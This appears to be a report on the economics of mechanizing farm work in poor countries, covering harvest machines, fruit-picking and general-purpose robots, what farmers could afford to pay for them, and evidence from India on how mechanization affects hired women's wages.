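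The wheat areas have advantages that are rare elsewhere in Ethiopia. They are fairly flat and free of stones, and some places have two harvests a year. Wheat ripens earlier in the warm lowlands than in the highlands, so combines can move uphill from November to February. Local brokers call a machine only after finding enough neighbouring fields to occupy it for at least a day. But in the Gojjam area, Orthodox holy days limited combines to about 15 working days a month, until church leaders and ministry officials agreed on 20 to 22.

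Making a combine self-driving would save little. If a driver earned $10 a day and harvested eight hectares a day, replacing him would save $1.25 a hectare, compared with the village's combine fee of about $136.

### Cotton

Cotton is harder to harvest than wheat because its bolls, the pods that hold the fibre, open over many weeks. Hand pickers return several times and take only the open bolls. A mechanical picker makes one or two passes, pulling out the fibre with rows of rotating barbed spindles. It works well only if nearly all the bolls are open and few leaves are in the way.

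Cotton growers in Xinjiang, in north-west China, changed the crop to suit picking machines. They plant short, compact varieties close together, with the lowest bolls about 20 cm above the ground. They stop the plants' growth with chemicals, then spray a defoliant two or three weeks before the harvest, often from a drone, so that the leaves fall and the remaining bolls open. The Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organization that runs large farms, began testing machines in the 1990s. Machines picked about 70% of the region's cotton in 2020 and around 90% by 2024.

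Hardly anyone in India or West Africa harvests cotton by machine. The figures below are rounded, and the picking costs are rough estimates from typical piece rates or daily wages.

| | Xinjiang | India | West Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked by machine | About 90% | Almost none | Almost none |
| Typical cotton land per farm | Many hectares, often in large blocks | One or two hectares | One to a few hectares |
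| Plants | Short, dense, ready together | Often bushy, opening over many weeks | Opening over several weeks |
| Yield of unprocessed cotton | 5.5 tonnes a hectare | 1.3 tonnes | 1 tonne |
| Pay for picking | 2 yuan a kilogram | 10 rupees a kilogram | $2 a day |
| Hand picking per hectare | $1,550 | $155 | $65 |

Machine picking in Xinjiang costs very roughly $380 a hectare. That is a quarter of the cost of hand picking there, but more than twice the cost of hand picking in India and nearly six times its cost in West Africa.

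Low yields explain as much of this gap as low wages do. A picker in West Africa gathers perhaps 30 kg a day, so picking a hectare takes about 33 days. If the same field yielded 5.5 tonnes, picking it by hand would take over 180 days and, at $2 a day, cost almost as much as using the machine. Better seed, fertilizer and irrigation could therefore bring cotton machines to Mali or Benin sooner than better robots would.

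Xinjiang's path would be hard to copy for other reasons too. Its fields are flat and irrigated, and the state paid for much of the research. Machine-picked cotton also contains more leaf and dirt, so the factories that separate fibre from seed need extra cleaning equipment. The region's hand-picking wages may not reflect what willing workers would cost, because the United States and others accuse the authorities of forcing Uyghurs to pick cotton, which China denies.

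### Cane, groundnuts and cassava

Harvesting sugarcane, groundnuts and cassava takes more force than judgement, so AI makes it only a little easier. Australian growers have cut nearly all their sugarcane by machine for decades. A sugarcane harvester costs several hundred thousand dollars and needs long, straight rows, so it suits an African sugar estate better than the small farms around it.

A tractor can pull a blade under a row of groundnuts to lift the plants, and people or another machine then strip off the pods. A similar blade can loosen cassava roots, but workers usually still gather them and cut them from the stems. African farmers have been quicker to adopt machines for the stationary work that follows, such as shelling groundnuts and grating cassava.

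### How a robot picks a fruit

A picking robot has to find a fruit, judge whether it is ripe, reach it, detach it and put it down without damaging it. Zhu, Arunachalam and colleagues (2026) tested an apple-picking robot in two commercial orchards in Washington State in October 2025 and describe it in unusual detail in *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance*.

One apple-picking robot finds apples with a camera that records both colour and distance. Software outlines each apple and estimates where its centre is. When leaves hide almost all of an apple, the robot misses it or sends its arm to the wrong spot.

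The apple-picking robot tries every apple within reach without judging ripeness, which works only if nearly all the fruit is ripe. Blueberry pickers can't do this, because green and ripe berries grow in the same cluster. In tests of a blueberry gripper described in *CLASP* (2026), 90% of the berries it picked were ripe, compared with 98% for a person.

Branches make apples difficult for a robot arm to pick. When the arm pushes a branch aside, the apple may move before the arm reaches it. As the arm pulls back with the apple, a branch can knock the apple off.

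To detach an apple, the arm presses a soft silicone cup against it, holds it by suction and twists. The cup can still hold the apple when it is up to 1.5 cm off centre, so small errors in locating the fruit matter much less. Cutting a stalk requires more precision. In *Vision-guided Autonomous Dual-arm Extraction Robot for Bell Pepper Harvesting* (2026), 13 of the 17 failed attempts happened because the cutter missed the stalk.

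Peaches have no stalk that a machine can grip, and their skin tears easily. According to Guangming Net's *一个桃子，为什么难住了采摘机器人？* (2026), a team at China Agricultural University therefore built a soft gripper with a high-friction surface. The gripper can twist off a very soft peach while barely squeezing it, and a firm peach can take a tighter grip.

Finally, the apple robot drops its fruit onto foam-lined ramps that lead to a conveyor and a bin. Even this step causes damage. After a month in cold storage, 10.4% of hand-picked apples sent through the same equipment had punctured skin, compared with 6.5% of apples that skipped it.

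Some researchers train a single neural network to control the whole movement, usually by showing it examples. *HarvestPoint-ACT* (2026) compares several such systems on artificial fruit in a mock tree. Four standard systems reached the right fruit in 76–84% of attempts but never completed a pick. A new version, which is given the target fruit and picking point as explicit inputs, succeeded in 88% of attempts.

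### Speed, success and damage

Two Chinese machines are closer to everyday use. Technicians in Tianshui, in the north-west, are running a two-armed apple robot beside human pickers, according to Xinhua's *사람보다 2배 빨라...'디지털 브레인' 장착한 中 톈수이 사과 재배기지* (2026). Global Times' *As winter farming gets underway, robots take on tasks from crop management* (2026) describes a tracked robot that picks apples, pears and citrus, appeared at a farm show in Wuhan in November 2026, and has entered demonstration use.

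| Robot | Where | Success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples, Washington | Commercial orchards | 80% of 1,738 attempts | 7.5 seconds per arm |
| Apples, Tianshui | Working orchard | Not reported | 3.6–6 seconds per apple, both arms |
| Apples, pears and citrus, Wuhan | Demonstration use | Not reported | About 10 seconds per fruit |
| Blueberries | Field test | 23 of 25 attempts | 1.9 seconds per berry, gripper placed by hand |
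| Bell peppers | Artificial plants, real peppers | 30 of 47 attempts | 69 seconds per attempt |
| *HarvestPoint-ACT* | Mock tree, artificial fruit | 88% of attempts | 21.5 seconds per fruit |

The Washington robot would pick about 765 apples an hour if both arms were always busy and 80% of attempts succeeded. But it averaged only nine attempts at each stop before a person had to drive the tractor forward and realign the arms. If each move took 30 seconds, the rate would fall to about 400 an hour. Zhu and colleagues also left out stops where they were still calibrating the robot.

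Calculations for ideal conditions can be even more misleading. *Advancement and Field Evaluation of a Dual-arm Apple Harvesting Robot* (2025) gives a theoretical time of 2.25 seconds per apple for the team's previous robot, but that robot took 5.97 seconds per attempt in the field.

How much damage a robot appears to do depends on the apple variety and on when someone inspects the fruit. Right after picking, 91% of the newer robot's apples were in the top US grade, compared with 98% of apples picked by hand and put through the same handling equipment. Nearly all the difference came from one variety, Pink Lady. Another variety looked worse after a month in cold storage. Between 12% and 19% of the robot's apples had punctures, about two to three times the rate for ordinary hand picking, and a third had lost their stems. Such damage would cost an exporter more than a family selling apples the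 next morning.

Chinese state media report more impressive figures. Xinhua's *Meet China's AI fruit picker and robot farm dog* (2026) reports that a grape-harvesting robot causes under 5% damage and is up to ten times as efficient as a human, but doesn't describe the test. The headline of 人民網's *「双子」ロボットが平均7.5秒でリンゴ1個を収穫* (2026) reports that "twin" robots average 7.5 seconds per apple, which is close to the Washington result for one arm.

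Prices are hard to find because most of these machines are still prototypes, but their parts give some idea of the cost. The Washington robot carries two computers, an industrial vacuum and a petrol generator. Its graphics card alone cost over $4,000 when new, which is more than six years' pay at Malawi's minimum wage.

### What picking is worth at $2 a day

At 10 seconds per fruit, the Wuhan robot picks 360 an hour, or 72 kg if each weighs 200 g. This assumes it never misses a fruit or moves to another tree.

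A Beijing researcher told Xinhua that the apple-picking robot in Tianshui picks 600 to 1,000 apples an hour, about twice as fast as a person. That implies a person picks 300 to 500 apples, or 60 to 100 kg, an hour. This may be too low, because an experienced picker in Washington can fill six 400 kg bins in a day, or about 1,500 apples an hour. Someone climbing a tall tree in an African garden would be much slower.

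At the Chinese picking rate, a worker paid $2 for an eight-hour day picks apples for less than half a cent a kilogram. If the Wuhan robot worked 20 hours a day, it would replace two and a half such workers and save $5 a day in wages, or $300 over a 60-day season. With interest at 15%, a five-year life and yearly maintenance at a tenth of the purchase price, a hire service could pay at most $750 for the robot. If each robot needed its own attendant at the same wage, the attendants' pay would cancel the savings.

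At an American wage of $18 an hour, the same calculation gives a value of about $54,000, though faster human pickers would bring that down. If a robot picked ten times as fast as a person, as Xinhua says the grape picker does, it would be worth $7,500 to a hire service paying Malawian wages. Picking robots therefore need to become much faster and much cheaper before they are worth buying in the poorest countries.

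Slow picking is a bigger problem when each item is small. A robot that takes 10 seconds per item would gather about 1.4 kg of cotton bolls in an hour, or 0.6 kg of coffee cherries. A good coffee picker gathers that weight of cherries in under ten minutes.

Cocoa is different, because each pod is large and a hectare in West Africa yields only about 11,000 a year. At 10 seconds each, a robot could cut a year's pods in about 31 hours. But the pods ripen over several months, so a hire service would have to keep bringing the robot back for a few hours' work at a time. The robot would also have to cut each pod without damaging the bark, where the next flowers grow.

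### Changing the plant instead

Orchard owners can make robotic picking much easier by changing the shape of their trees. Growers at one of the Washington sites had trained apple trees into a flat wall, and those at the other had trained them into narrow columns. Both shapes keep the fruit near the outside, where a camera can see it and a short arm can reach it. Zhu and colleagues measured their 80% success rate in these orchards, and it would probably be lower in round, leafy trees.

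Breeders can sometimes remove the need to pick only the ripe fruit. Californian growers could switch to tomato harvesters in the 1960s because a breeder had developed tough-skinned tomatoes that ripened together. The machine cut the whole plant and shook off the fruit, which went to canneries. On flat land in Brazil, coffee machines straddle the row and shake down ripe and unripe cherries together, to be sorted later. Kenyan tea machines cut the top of the bush instead of picking individual shoots. In all three cases, growers accept a rougher harvest in return for needing fewer workers.

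Optical sorters make harvesting in one pass more attractive, because AI can judge the quality of fruit more easily on a conveyor than in a tree. A coffee cooperative could pick all its cherries at once and use a sorter to remove the unripe ones. But unripe cherries don't ripen after picking, so the farmer would lose part of the crop. Shaking machines also still need even rows and fairly gentle slopes.

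Smallholders can't easily change their trees. A new coffee or cocoa tree takes three or more years to bear fruit, and a family with half a hectare would have little other income while it waited. Posts and wires for a flat apple orchard cost thousands of dollars a hectare. Many families also grow coffee or cocoa among bananas, shade trees and food crops, which provide food and protection if one crop fails. Clearing these other plants to make room for a robot would cost them more than the picking does. The Wuhan robot can climb slopes of up to 35 degrees, so hills may be less of an obstacle than the way families plant.

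Vegetables are easier to change because farmers sow them every season. Next year, a Malawian tomato grower could try a variety that ripens all at once. But she would have to sell the whole crop in one week, probably at a low price, instead of taking a few baskets to market each week for two months. Unless a cannery or exporter agrees to buy the whole crop, she has good reason to keep growing varieties that need picking by hand.

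## Could general-purpose robots overturn the expected order?

A general-purpose robot could disrupt the usual order of mechanization, because one machine might weed, transplant and pick fruit once someone taught it how. The software is improving quickly, but developers have published very few results from working farms. A robot that replaces one worker at $3 a day is worth only about $1,500, so in low-income economies the cost of buying these robots and keeping them running will probably hold them back longer than the software will.

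### One model for many tasks

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on many tasks, often with several types of robot, so that teaching it another task takes much less data. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe one from the American company Physical Intelligence. They started with a model that had already learned to connect pictures with words, then trained it on recordings of robots at work. The recordings pair the camera images and joint positions at each moment with the movements that followed. Given new images and an instruction, the model predicts the next short series of movements. The robot carries out some or all of them, and the model predicts again.

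Good demonstrations are expensive, so the team also trained the model on poor ones, including failures, and on videos of people doing tasks by hand. A model trained on this mixture would normally imitate an average of good and bad work. To prevent this, the team labelled recordings with their speed, a quality score from one to five, and any mistakes. An operator can then ask for fast, high-quality work without mistakes, and the model imitates the better examples.

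The robots could fold laundry, peel vegetables and use an espresso machine without extra training for each job. The model also folded T-shirts on a type of robot that had never done laundry in training. It did about as well as expert operators did when they first tried the task with that robot by remote control.

Generalist's GEN-1.5 model can attempt a new task after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, according to 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*. After learning to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, the robot was able to do it with a banana instead. Generalist compares the demonstration to a reminder of something the model can already almost do. Pulling a weed out of wet clay may need far more teaching if nothing in the training data resembles it.

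For a farm, the main attraction of a general-purpose robot is that it could work for most of the year. Maize in central Malawi takes 217 person-days a hectare, spread from June to April. A weeding robot would stand idle for most of that time, while a general-purpose robot could also plant and harvest. Companies can already adapt a general model to their own machines. In *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), Physical Intelligence invites them to upload recordings from their robots for further training. Its partners include a firm named AgRobotics and a dairy business.

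Even a very capable robot wouldn't replace every other machine. Ploughing a hectare takes about 28 kilowatt-hours before losses. A robot that could sustain a tenth of a horsepower, as a person can, would need about 47 eight-hour days to supply that much energy, which is no faster than many individual farmers with hoes. Tractors, pumps and threshers would still be better for power-intensive tasks. The robot could change the order by making it possible to automate several control-intensive tasks at around the same time, perhaps in villages that don't yet have a tractor.

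### What the robots can do so far

Scores on robot tests rose sharply in late 2026. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), published by Playground, a firm that sells robot evaluations, tracks five benchmarks over nearly two years. The share of tasks that the best system completed reliably rose from 17% in August 2025 to 25% in August 2026, then to 43% by November. Two general AI models that control robots by writing code, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, now rank above every model built specifically for robots.

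Robots still fail at most of the hardest tasks. On one benchmark that uses real robots, the leading AI model completes one in ten tasks, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. The computing alone costs more than two months' pay at Malawi's minimum wage. On a companion benchmark run in simulation, the leader succeeds 36% of the time, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026).

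Robots can be extremely reliable in a factory. Shanghai Observer's *打破两个全球纪录，智元第1.5万台机器人下线，6天直播成功率99.99%* (2026) reports that eight robots from the Chinese company AgiBot loaded and sorted more than 17,000 tablet computers at a testing station over six days, with a success rate of 99.99%. Engineers had spent over 100 days fixing about 60 problems on that line, and the factory's robotics manager said each new job still needed its own training.

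Plants vary much more than tablets, and the best recent results on crops come mostly from robots designed for one crop, often in greenhouses. In *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Path-Safe Target Reaching in Robotic Harvesting* (2026), a robot arm made 144 attempts to harvest lettuce. It reached 136 plants, cut 124, kept hold of 111 and put 108 in the basket, a 75% success rate. *Force Sensor-Based Picking Pattern Analysis and Two-Jaw Gripper Design* (2026) reports that a cherry-tomato robot in a commercial greenhouse in Abu Dhabi succeeded in 85% of its trials and took 8.4 seconds per fruit.

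The lettuce robot learned to reach for plants in simulation, and that skill carried over well to the greenhouse, but it lost more plants while cutting and holding them. *Vision-guided Autonomous Dual-arm Extraction Robot for Bell Pepper Harvesting* reports a similar problem. Its robot harvested 92.3% of peppers in simulation but 30 of 47 (64%) on artificial plants. Faster computers can therefore speed up some of the training, but developers still need to test their robots on real crops.

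### Humanoids in the tea garden

Humanoids are the best-known general-purpose robots. Their roughly human shape could, in principle, let them use a farmer's existing tools and step over bunds that stop wheeled machines.

In May 2026, plantation staff in Hangzhou were teaching a humanoid robot to pick Longjing, a premium green tea, according to a photo caption in Global Times' *Robot tea picker* (2026). Software identified suitable leaves, and the robot plucked them with its mechanical hands. Zuo's *Will China's AI-powered agribots repeat its EV success story?* (2026) identifies the robot as an AgiBot A2 in a photo caption. The photographs show a training session, not a commercial harvest, and neither caption gives a speed or success rate.

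In another tea trial, part of the publicity for a robot sports event, a robotic hand picked, roasted and pressed tea in Fuding, in south-east China (CCTV News, 2026). OKDiario's *China put humanoid robots in the tea mountains*, citing another branch of the same broadcaster, adds that the robots failed repeatedly before finishing their tasks. Tea leaves are thin and easily bruised, and the ground was uneven.

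A robot built only for picking tea is a more useful benchmark. In field tests described in *名优茶采摘机器人收获试验*, it successfully picked 61.3% of the buds and took about 1.5 seconds per bud. Its developers estimate that it works about as fast as one person. A humanoid would have to do considerably better to be worth buying in Malawi, where tea is a major export and hiring a picker costs far less than in Hangzhou. Malawian tea estates can also use simpler machines that cut the top of the bush.

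In the Longjing tea harvest, four-legged robots already carry fresh leaves through hilly gardens to workshops, which must receive them within an hour of picking, according to *Robot tea farmers boost spring harvest in Hangzhou* (2026). Using robots for this job fits the old order of mechanization, because carrying tea takes more power and less judgement than picking it.

Manufacturers shipped over 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research (2026), which expects more than 50,000 for the whole year. AgiBot shipped about 9,700 in the first half and its Chinese rival Unitree more than 7,000. Over 60% of the first-half shipments went to entertainment, data collection and research, about 19% to customer service, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. That leaves at most 3% for all other uses, including farming.

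Even the farm-machinery company AGCO is starting with humanoids in a factory. From 2027, it plans to test Digit, a humanoid from Agility Robotics, at sorting parts and moving containers (Martin, 2026, *Humanoid Robots Bring New Era of Factory Innovation*). The pilot could help AGCO build tractors more cheaply, but it won't show whether a humanoid can work in a field.

### The case for speed

AI may soon do much of the research needed to improve robots. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI has sped up progress at the AI company Anthropic to about 1.7 times its earlier pace. They expect AI to become capable of replacing the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

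Automated researchers could find ways to train robots from fewer examples or simulate plants more accurately. A company could then copy the better model to every compatible robot. Playground's results suggest how quickly this could happen. If progress continues at its pace since September, the best system would finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks within a year, at about $12 each.

AI could eventually make the robots themselves cheaper too. If robots could build other robots, human labour would add much less to their price. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, researcher Ajeya Cotra discusses AI systems that run mines, factories and robots without human help. She thinks such systems are nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks they may never arrive.

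Robot hardware prices are falling. A Hangzhou company told China Daily that it had cut the cost of a tea-picking robot arm from about 100,000 yuan to under 10,000 (about $1,400), and its weight from 85 to 22 kg. Noetix sells a child-sized humanoid, Bumi, for 9,998 yuan, according to Daily Maverick. Both prices would have seemed very low for a robot a few years ago, though the arm still needs a vehicle to carry it and Bumi is far too small for most farm work.

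China also has strong reasons to put robots on farms, since its agricultural workforce has more than halved in two decades. In 2026 the industry and agriculture ministries published a list of 55 typical uses for farm robots: 42 in growing crops, nine in livestock and four in processing. One example in Global Times' *As winter farming gets underway, robots take on tasks* (2026) is a four-legged robot that patrols a cattle farm, counts the animals and measures their temperature.

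Zhao Feng, founder of the farm-robot company GrainCore Dynamics, told Zuo that AI gives China's farm-machinery makers a chance to repeat the country's success with electric cars. Chinese carmakers spent 30 years failing to match the best foreign petrol engines, then overtook their rivals in ten years by switching to electric cars.

Zhao's company would benefit if investors agreed with him, but his comparison has some merit. Robots and electric cars both need motors, batteries and electronics, which China makes cheaply. DJI's farm drones are a closer precedent, because farmers across Asia started hiring them as prices fell.

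The comparison with electric cars is weaker for Africa, because a household that buys an electric car was usually going to buy a car anyway, while a Malawian family that bought a robot would be replacing a hoe and its own labour. The examples from China's official programme are also mostly specialized machines. China's push could therefore bring cheap weeding robots to Africa before general-purpose ones.

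### The case for delay

Robots have very little farm data to learn from. The bank Nomura estimates that developers needed about 10 million hours of high-quality recordings of physical work in 2026 but had about 500,000, according to Wallstreetcn's *智元2万台下线后，场景开始“造”机器人* (2026). 新浪网's *会功夫茶的机器人，TA来了！* (2026) reports that AgiBot's indoor data centre can produce over 1,000 hours a day, using 200 robots and more than 400 people. At 1,000 hours a day, one such centre would need 26 years to fill the gap.

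Low wages could make farm recordings cheap. Ai and colleagues already train on first-person videos. At Malawi's minimum wage, filming 1,000 hours of weeding would cost about $250 in labour, plus cameras and supervision. But video doesn't record how hard the weeder pulled. A company also won't pay even a small sum unless it expects customers. The seasons also slow testing. A team that misses the weeks after the first rains in Malawi has to wait a year or find a similar field elsewhere.

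Dirt and rain are another obstacle. When AgiBot placed over 300 robots in a Chinese theme park in September 2026, the park's owner chose an indoor site partly because the robots still struggled outdoors. Using them in the rain needed more research. Maize farmers need the most help with weeding during the rainy season, when grit and water can get into a robot's joints.

The park also provides reliable power, a dedicated section of the mobile network and about one attendant for every three robots. AgiBot hopes to reach one for every 20. One of the company's presidents thinks robots may need another three to five years before they can move between settings without adjustment, as people do. That would mean 2029 to 2031, and such robots would probably be tried elsewhere before they were tried on farms in Malawi.

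A robot that depends on remote computers won't work well where the phone signal is poor. Physical Intelligence reports that some of its early users had connection problems, even though they were in places such as Japan, Switzerland and the United States. Developers can avoid this by running a smaller model on the robot. The strawberry-picking arm in *Pedicel-Targeted Strawberry Harvesting via Imitation Learning on a Low-Cost Teleoperated Robotic Arm* (2026) carries its own computer, an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin. But the developer version of that computer cost about $2,000 at launch, not including the arm.

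A humanoid robot would be harder to repair than a tractor or pump. It has dozens of joints, each with a motor, gears and sensors, and one broken wrist could stop it working. Repairing it would also require someone who could tell whether a fault was mechanical or in the software.

High wages give makers of general-purpose robots a reason to serve richer countries first, as happened with specialized farm robots. Factories and warehouses also offer smooth floors, year-round work and technicians. As long as manufacturers can sell every robot they make to such customers, they have little reason to design one for muddy African fields.

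Forecasts of rapid AI progress don't always cover farm work. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI capable of automating all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They are not predicting when a robot will be able to weed a field, so their forecast could be correct even if most Malawian farmers were still using hoes.

### How much could a farmer pay for one?

The break-even formula can also give the highest price worth paying for a robot. In this example, a robot saves $600 a year by replacing one worker who earns $3 a day for 200 days. The buyer pays 15% interest, the robot lasts five years, and maintenance costs 10% of the purchase price each year.

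Repaying the purchase takes 29.8% of the price each year. With maintenance, the yearly cost is 39.8%, so

maximum price = $600 ÷ 0.398 ≈ $1,500

This leaves nothing for energy, supervision or profit. The limit falls to about $1,000 at Malawi's minimum wage of about $2 a day and rises to $72,000 at $18 an hour for eight hours a day.

The next table shows how the limit changes when the robot does the work of several people. The last two columns include $100 a year for energy and the wages of attendants, who also earn $3 a day.

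| Workers replaced by one robot | Maximum price before energy and supervision | With one attendant for three robots | With one attendant for each robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,500 | $750 | Not worth using |
| 3 | $4,500 | $3,750 | $2,750 |
| 5 | $7,550 | $6,800 | $5,750 |
| 10 | $15,050 | $14,300 | $13,300 |

Supervision matters most when the robot is slow. A robot that does one person's work but needs a full-time attendant would lose money even if it were free, whereas the attendant makes little difference if the robot does the work of ten people.

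A slow robot could replace more people by working day and night, but it would need lights, charged batteries and enough work. Most humanoids run for about three hours. AgiBot has extended the running time of one range of robots to 10 hours, but that figure is for entertaining visitors, and hoeing would probably drain the battery sooner.

The strongest economic argument for general-purpose robots on small farms is that they can work on more days, which makes them worth more than specialized robots that work at the same speed. If the robot in the example could only weed, and had customers for just 30 days a year, its maximum price would fall from $1,500 to about $225.

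But specialized machines are often much faster. In the Ethiopian village where workers took nine days to harvest and thresh a quarter of a hectare, a combine that cuts eight hectares a day does the work of nearly 300 people. A $100,000 combine can therefore be worth buying where a $5,000 humanoid would not be. A two-armed humanoid can't speed up grain harvesting nearly as much, though it might compete in picking vegetables, where no fast machine exists.

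The assumed five-year life may be too long. AgiBot's managers told reporters that costs depend heavily on whether a customer uses a robot for two years or three. In the one-worker example, a three-year life lowers the maximum price to about $1,100 and a two-year life to about $850. Hire services could spread the purchase cost over many farms, but a robot would still be worth no more than the work it does.

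### What would show which case is right?

Robot tests will provide the first evidence. If the recent pace continues, the best system would finish about nine in ten of the hardest tasks on Playground's real-robot benchmark by November 2027. It would finish about a quarter if progress returns to its two-year trend. A result near nine in ten would greatly weaken the argument that software will delay general-purpose robots, but it would barely affect the arguments about price and repair.

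A season of ordinary farm work would be much better evidence. One robot would have to do two different jobs, such as weeding and harvesting, on fields that its developers had not prepared. The developers would need to report the area covered, the crop damaged, and every time a person had to help. If farmers could teach the robot the second job in a day, it would have an advantage over two specialized ones. If robots repeatedly succeeded in greenhouses but then failed outdoors, that would support the case for delay.

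Sales figures could help too, if Counterpoint or another firm started counting farm robots separately. Forecasts of total sales are less useful because they could come true even if none of the robots went to smallholders. IDC (2026) expects more than 510,000 humanoid shipments by 2030, while the research firm Omdia, cited by Fortune (2026), thinks annual shipments of advanced robots could pass a million in the early 2030s.

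Unsubsidized hire services would provide the most convincing evidence. They would probably appear first in places such as Kerala, where farm workers earn several times as much as in Malawi, so a robot can cost more and still pay for itself. If a service there couldn't make money from weeding and picking, one in Malawi would have little chance. If it did make money, the next questions would be whether its robots still worked after three rainy seasons and who was repairing them.

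## Do farm workers lose out when a task is automated?

People who earn wages from a task usually lose income when a machine takes it over, unless they can get other work, while families who did the task unpaid mostly gain time. Most farm work in low-income economies is unpaid, so more people are likely to gain time than lose wages, but those who lose wages tend to be among the poorest. The best evidence comes from ordinary machines in India and Kenya, because too few farms use robots for anyone to have measured their effect on workers.

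### How a machine changes what people earn

The most direct effect is that farmers hire people for fewer days. If there are no other jobs nearby, workers compete for the days that remain. Pay then falls for everyone who does the task, including people who work for farmers without the machine.

A machine can also create work by letting farmers cultivate more land. In Pingali's surveys, farms with draught animals were about twice the size of farms without them, and families did most of the extra weeding and harvesting by hand. A machine that raises yields adds days of work at harvest. Neither effect creates much work where farmers already cultivate all the land and yields stay the same.

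Workers who lose days of paid work may find better jobs elsewhere, if such jobs exist and the workers are free to travel. A family that did the task itself loses no wages. Its members can rest, earn money off the farm or catch up on other work.

### More tractor work in Karnataka

In 2019, Caunedo and Kala gave scratch cards to about 7,100 farmers in 190 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka (*Mechanizing Agriculture*, 2021). Winning cards carried a subsidy of 2,100 or 3,500 rupees (about $30 or $50), enough to hire machines from a nearby service for two or three hours. Some winners received half of the subsidy in cash. Winning was random, so later differences between winners and other farmers should come from the subsidy.

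Winners were 30 percentage points more likely to hire from the service, and they used machines for about 1.4 more hours an acre (an acre is 0.4 hectares). They used almost all of that time to prepare land, the only stage that farmers there had mechanized. Most of the labour they saved was in later stages:

| Days of work an acre | Farmers without vouchers | Change over the season | Change in land preparation |
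|---|---|---|---|
| Family men | 14.5 | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| Family women | 9.0 | −1.5 | −0.1 |
| Hired men | 27.8 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Hired women | 38.0 | −4.4 | No clear change |

In a revised version of their paper, Caunedo and Kala (2022) explain that deep, repeated tillage leaves fewer weeds and helps farmers plant in even rows, which makes later work easier to check. Hand weeding was the job that households most often gave to hired women.

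Men in the family supervised the workers on 88% of farms, and hired men did so on only 3%. On farms with a voucher, each supervising relative oversaw about 1.6 more hired workers than the usual 25. These farms had not hired more workers, but they needed less of the family's time to supervise them.

On a farm of average size, 3.3 acres, hired women's work falls by about 15 paid days a season. That is a large drop to attribute to a few extra hours with a tractor, and the estimate is imprecise, since the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 21%. The drop was only about a third as large among winners who took half the subsidy in cash, although that difference could be due to chance.

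The vouchers had no clear effect on farm profits. Winners' income from outside farming grew faster than other farmers' did, but was not clearly higher by the end, so it is uncertain how much families earned with the time they saved. Much of the benefit may have been rest. In a later summary, Caunedo and Kala estimate that the vouchers were worth as much to a farming household as a 7.6% rise in consumption, with two-thirds of the gain coming from leisure. They estimated a total of 0.9% in their 2021 version, so the figure depends heavily on the model. It covers only farming households, so it leaves out what the hired women lost.

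### Fewer transplanting days in Telangana

Brownstone (2025), in *Labor Market Effects of Agricultural Mechanization*, studied drum seeders, which replace transplanting altogether. In the state of Telangana, he worked with the government to supply seeders to 205 randomly chosen villages and train farmers there. Local councils rented out the seeders. Another 137 villages received only the usual advice.

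The area sown this way rose from 14 to 50 acres per village, and the share of farmers using a seeder rose from 1% to 4%. Transplanting an acre takes about ten days of work, so each village lost around 360 days of transplanting work. Farmers hired women for 7% fewer days an acre and did not replace them with relatives.

Pay fell too. ATAI's *Leveraging Local Governments to Support Rice Mechanization in India*, a summary of the trial, reports that farmers in villages with seeders paid 5,441 rupees to have an acre transplanted, compared with 5,777 in the other villages. This 6% drop affected women whose own employers had never used a seeder.

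Suppose the women of a village used to transplant for 100 days at 578 rupees a day, and now do so for 93 days at 544 rupees. Their total earnings fall by an eighth, from 57,800 rupees to about 50,600. Over two-fifths of that loss comes from lower daily pay, which a count of lost jobs or days would not capture.

Even a small number of seeders could lower wages, because seedlings have to go into the field within a short period and farmers bid against each other for the same women on the busiest days. When a few large farmers switch to seeders and stop bidding, the highest wages disappear. The remaining farmers don't hire more people when pay falls, because an acre of rice needs about the same amount of transplanting whatever the wage.

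The women had few alternatives. Only 2.5% worked outside their village during the main season, whereas men commonly travel for work. India has a public scheme that offers rural households paid manual work, but it often closes when farms are busiest. Over two weeks, transplanters in the villages with seeders wanted six more days of this work than they could get, compared with four in the other villages. Brownstone found no sign that the women had moved into other jobs.

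Farmers' total profits rose by 6%, and their profits from rice rose by 9%, from $216 to $236 an acre. Cheaper and less frequent transplanting explains only about $9 of the $20 increase. The rest would have to come from other savings or slightly better harvests, for which the evidence is weaker.

Brownstone estimates that roughly the bottom fifth of households lost income and that the largest landowners gained most. More than half of the women who work as farm labourers come from households with land, so a family might have saved on its own planting while a wife or daughter earned less on the neighbours' fields.

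These results cover one season. Brownstone cites research on Italy, where machines replaced women in the rice fields in the 1950s. Rice-growing regions there later had more women in paid work than other regions. The Telangana women might also find better jobs in time, but Italy's economy was growing very fast in those years.

### Why the two results differ

| | Karnataka | Telangana |
|---|---|---|
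| Who received help | Individual farmers | Whole villages |
| Task done by machine or tool | Preparing land | Planting rice |
| Hired women's days | Down 4.4 an acre (12%) | Down 0.7 an acre (7%) |
| Family's days | Down for men and women | No clear change |
| Wages | Could not detect a village-wide change | Down 6% |
| Farm profits | No clear change | Up 6% |

The seeder replaced paid work. In Karnataka, the tractor directly replaced some family work and indirectly reduced later work, so much of the saving was in unpaid time, which doesn't show up in profits.

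Brownstone compared whole villages, which are nearly separate labour markets for women, so that experiment could detect a fall in women's wages. Caunedo and Kala compared farmers with and without vouchers in the same villages. If the vouchers had lowered the going wage, both groups would have paid less, and the comparison would have missed the fall. Women in Karnataka may therefore have lost pay as well as days of work.

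In both states hired women lost the most paid work, even though men usually prepare the land in Karnataka. A forecast of displacement has to cover the whole season, because automating one task can take paid work away from people who do another.

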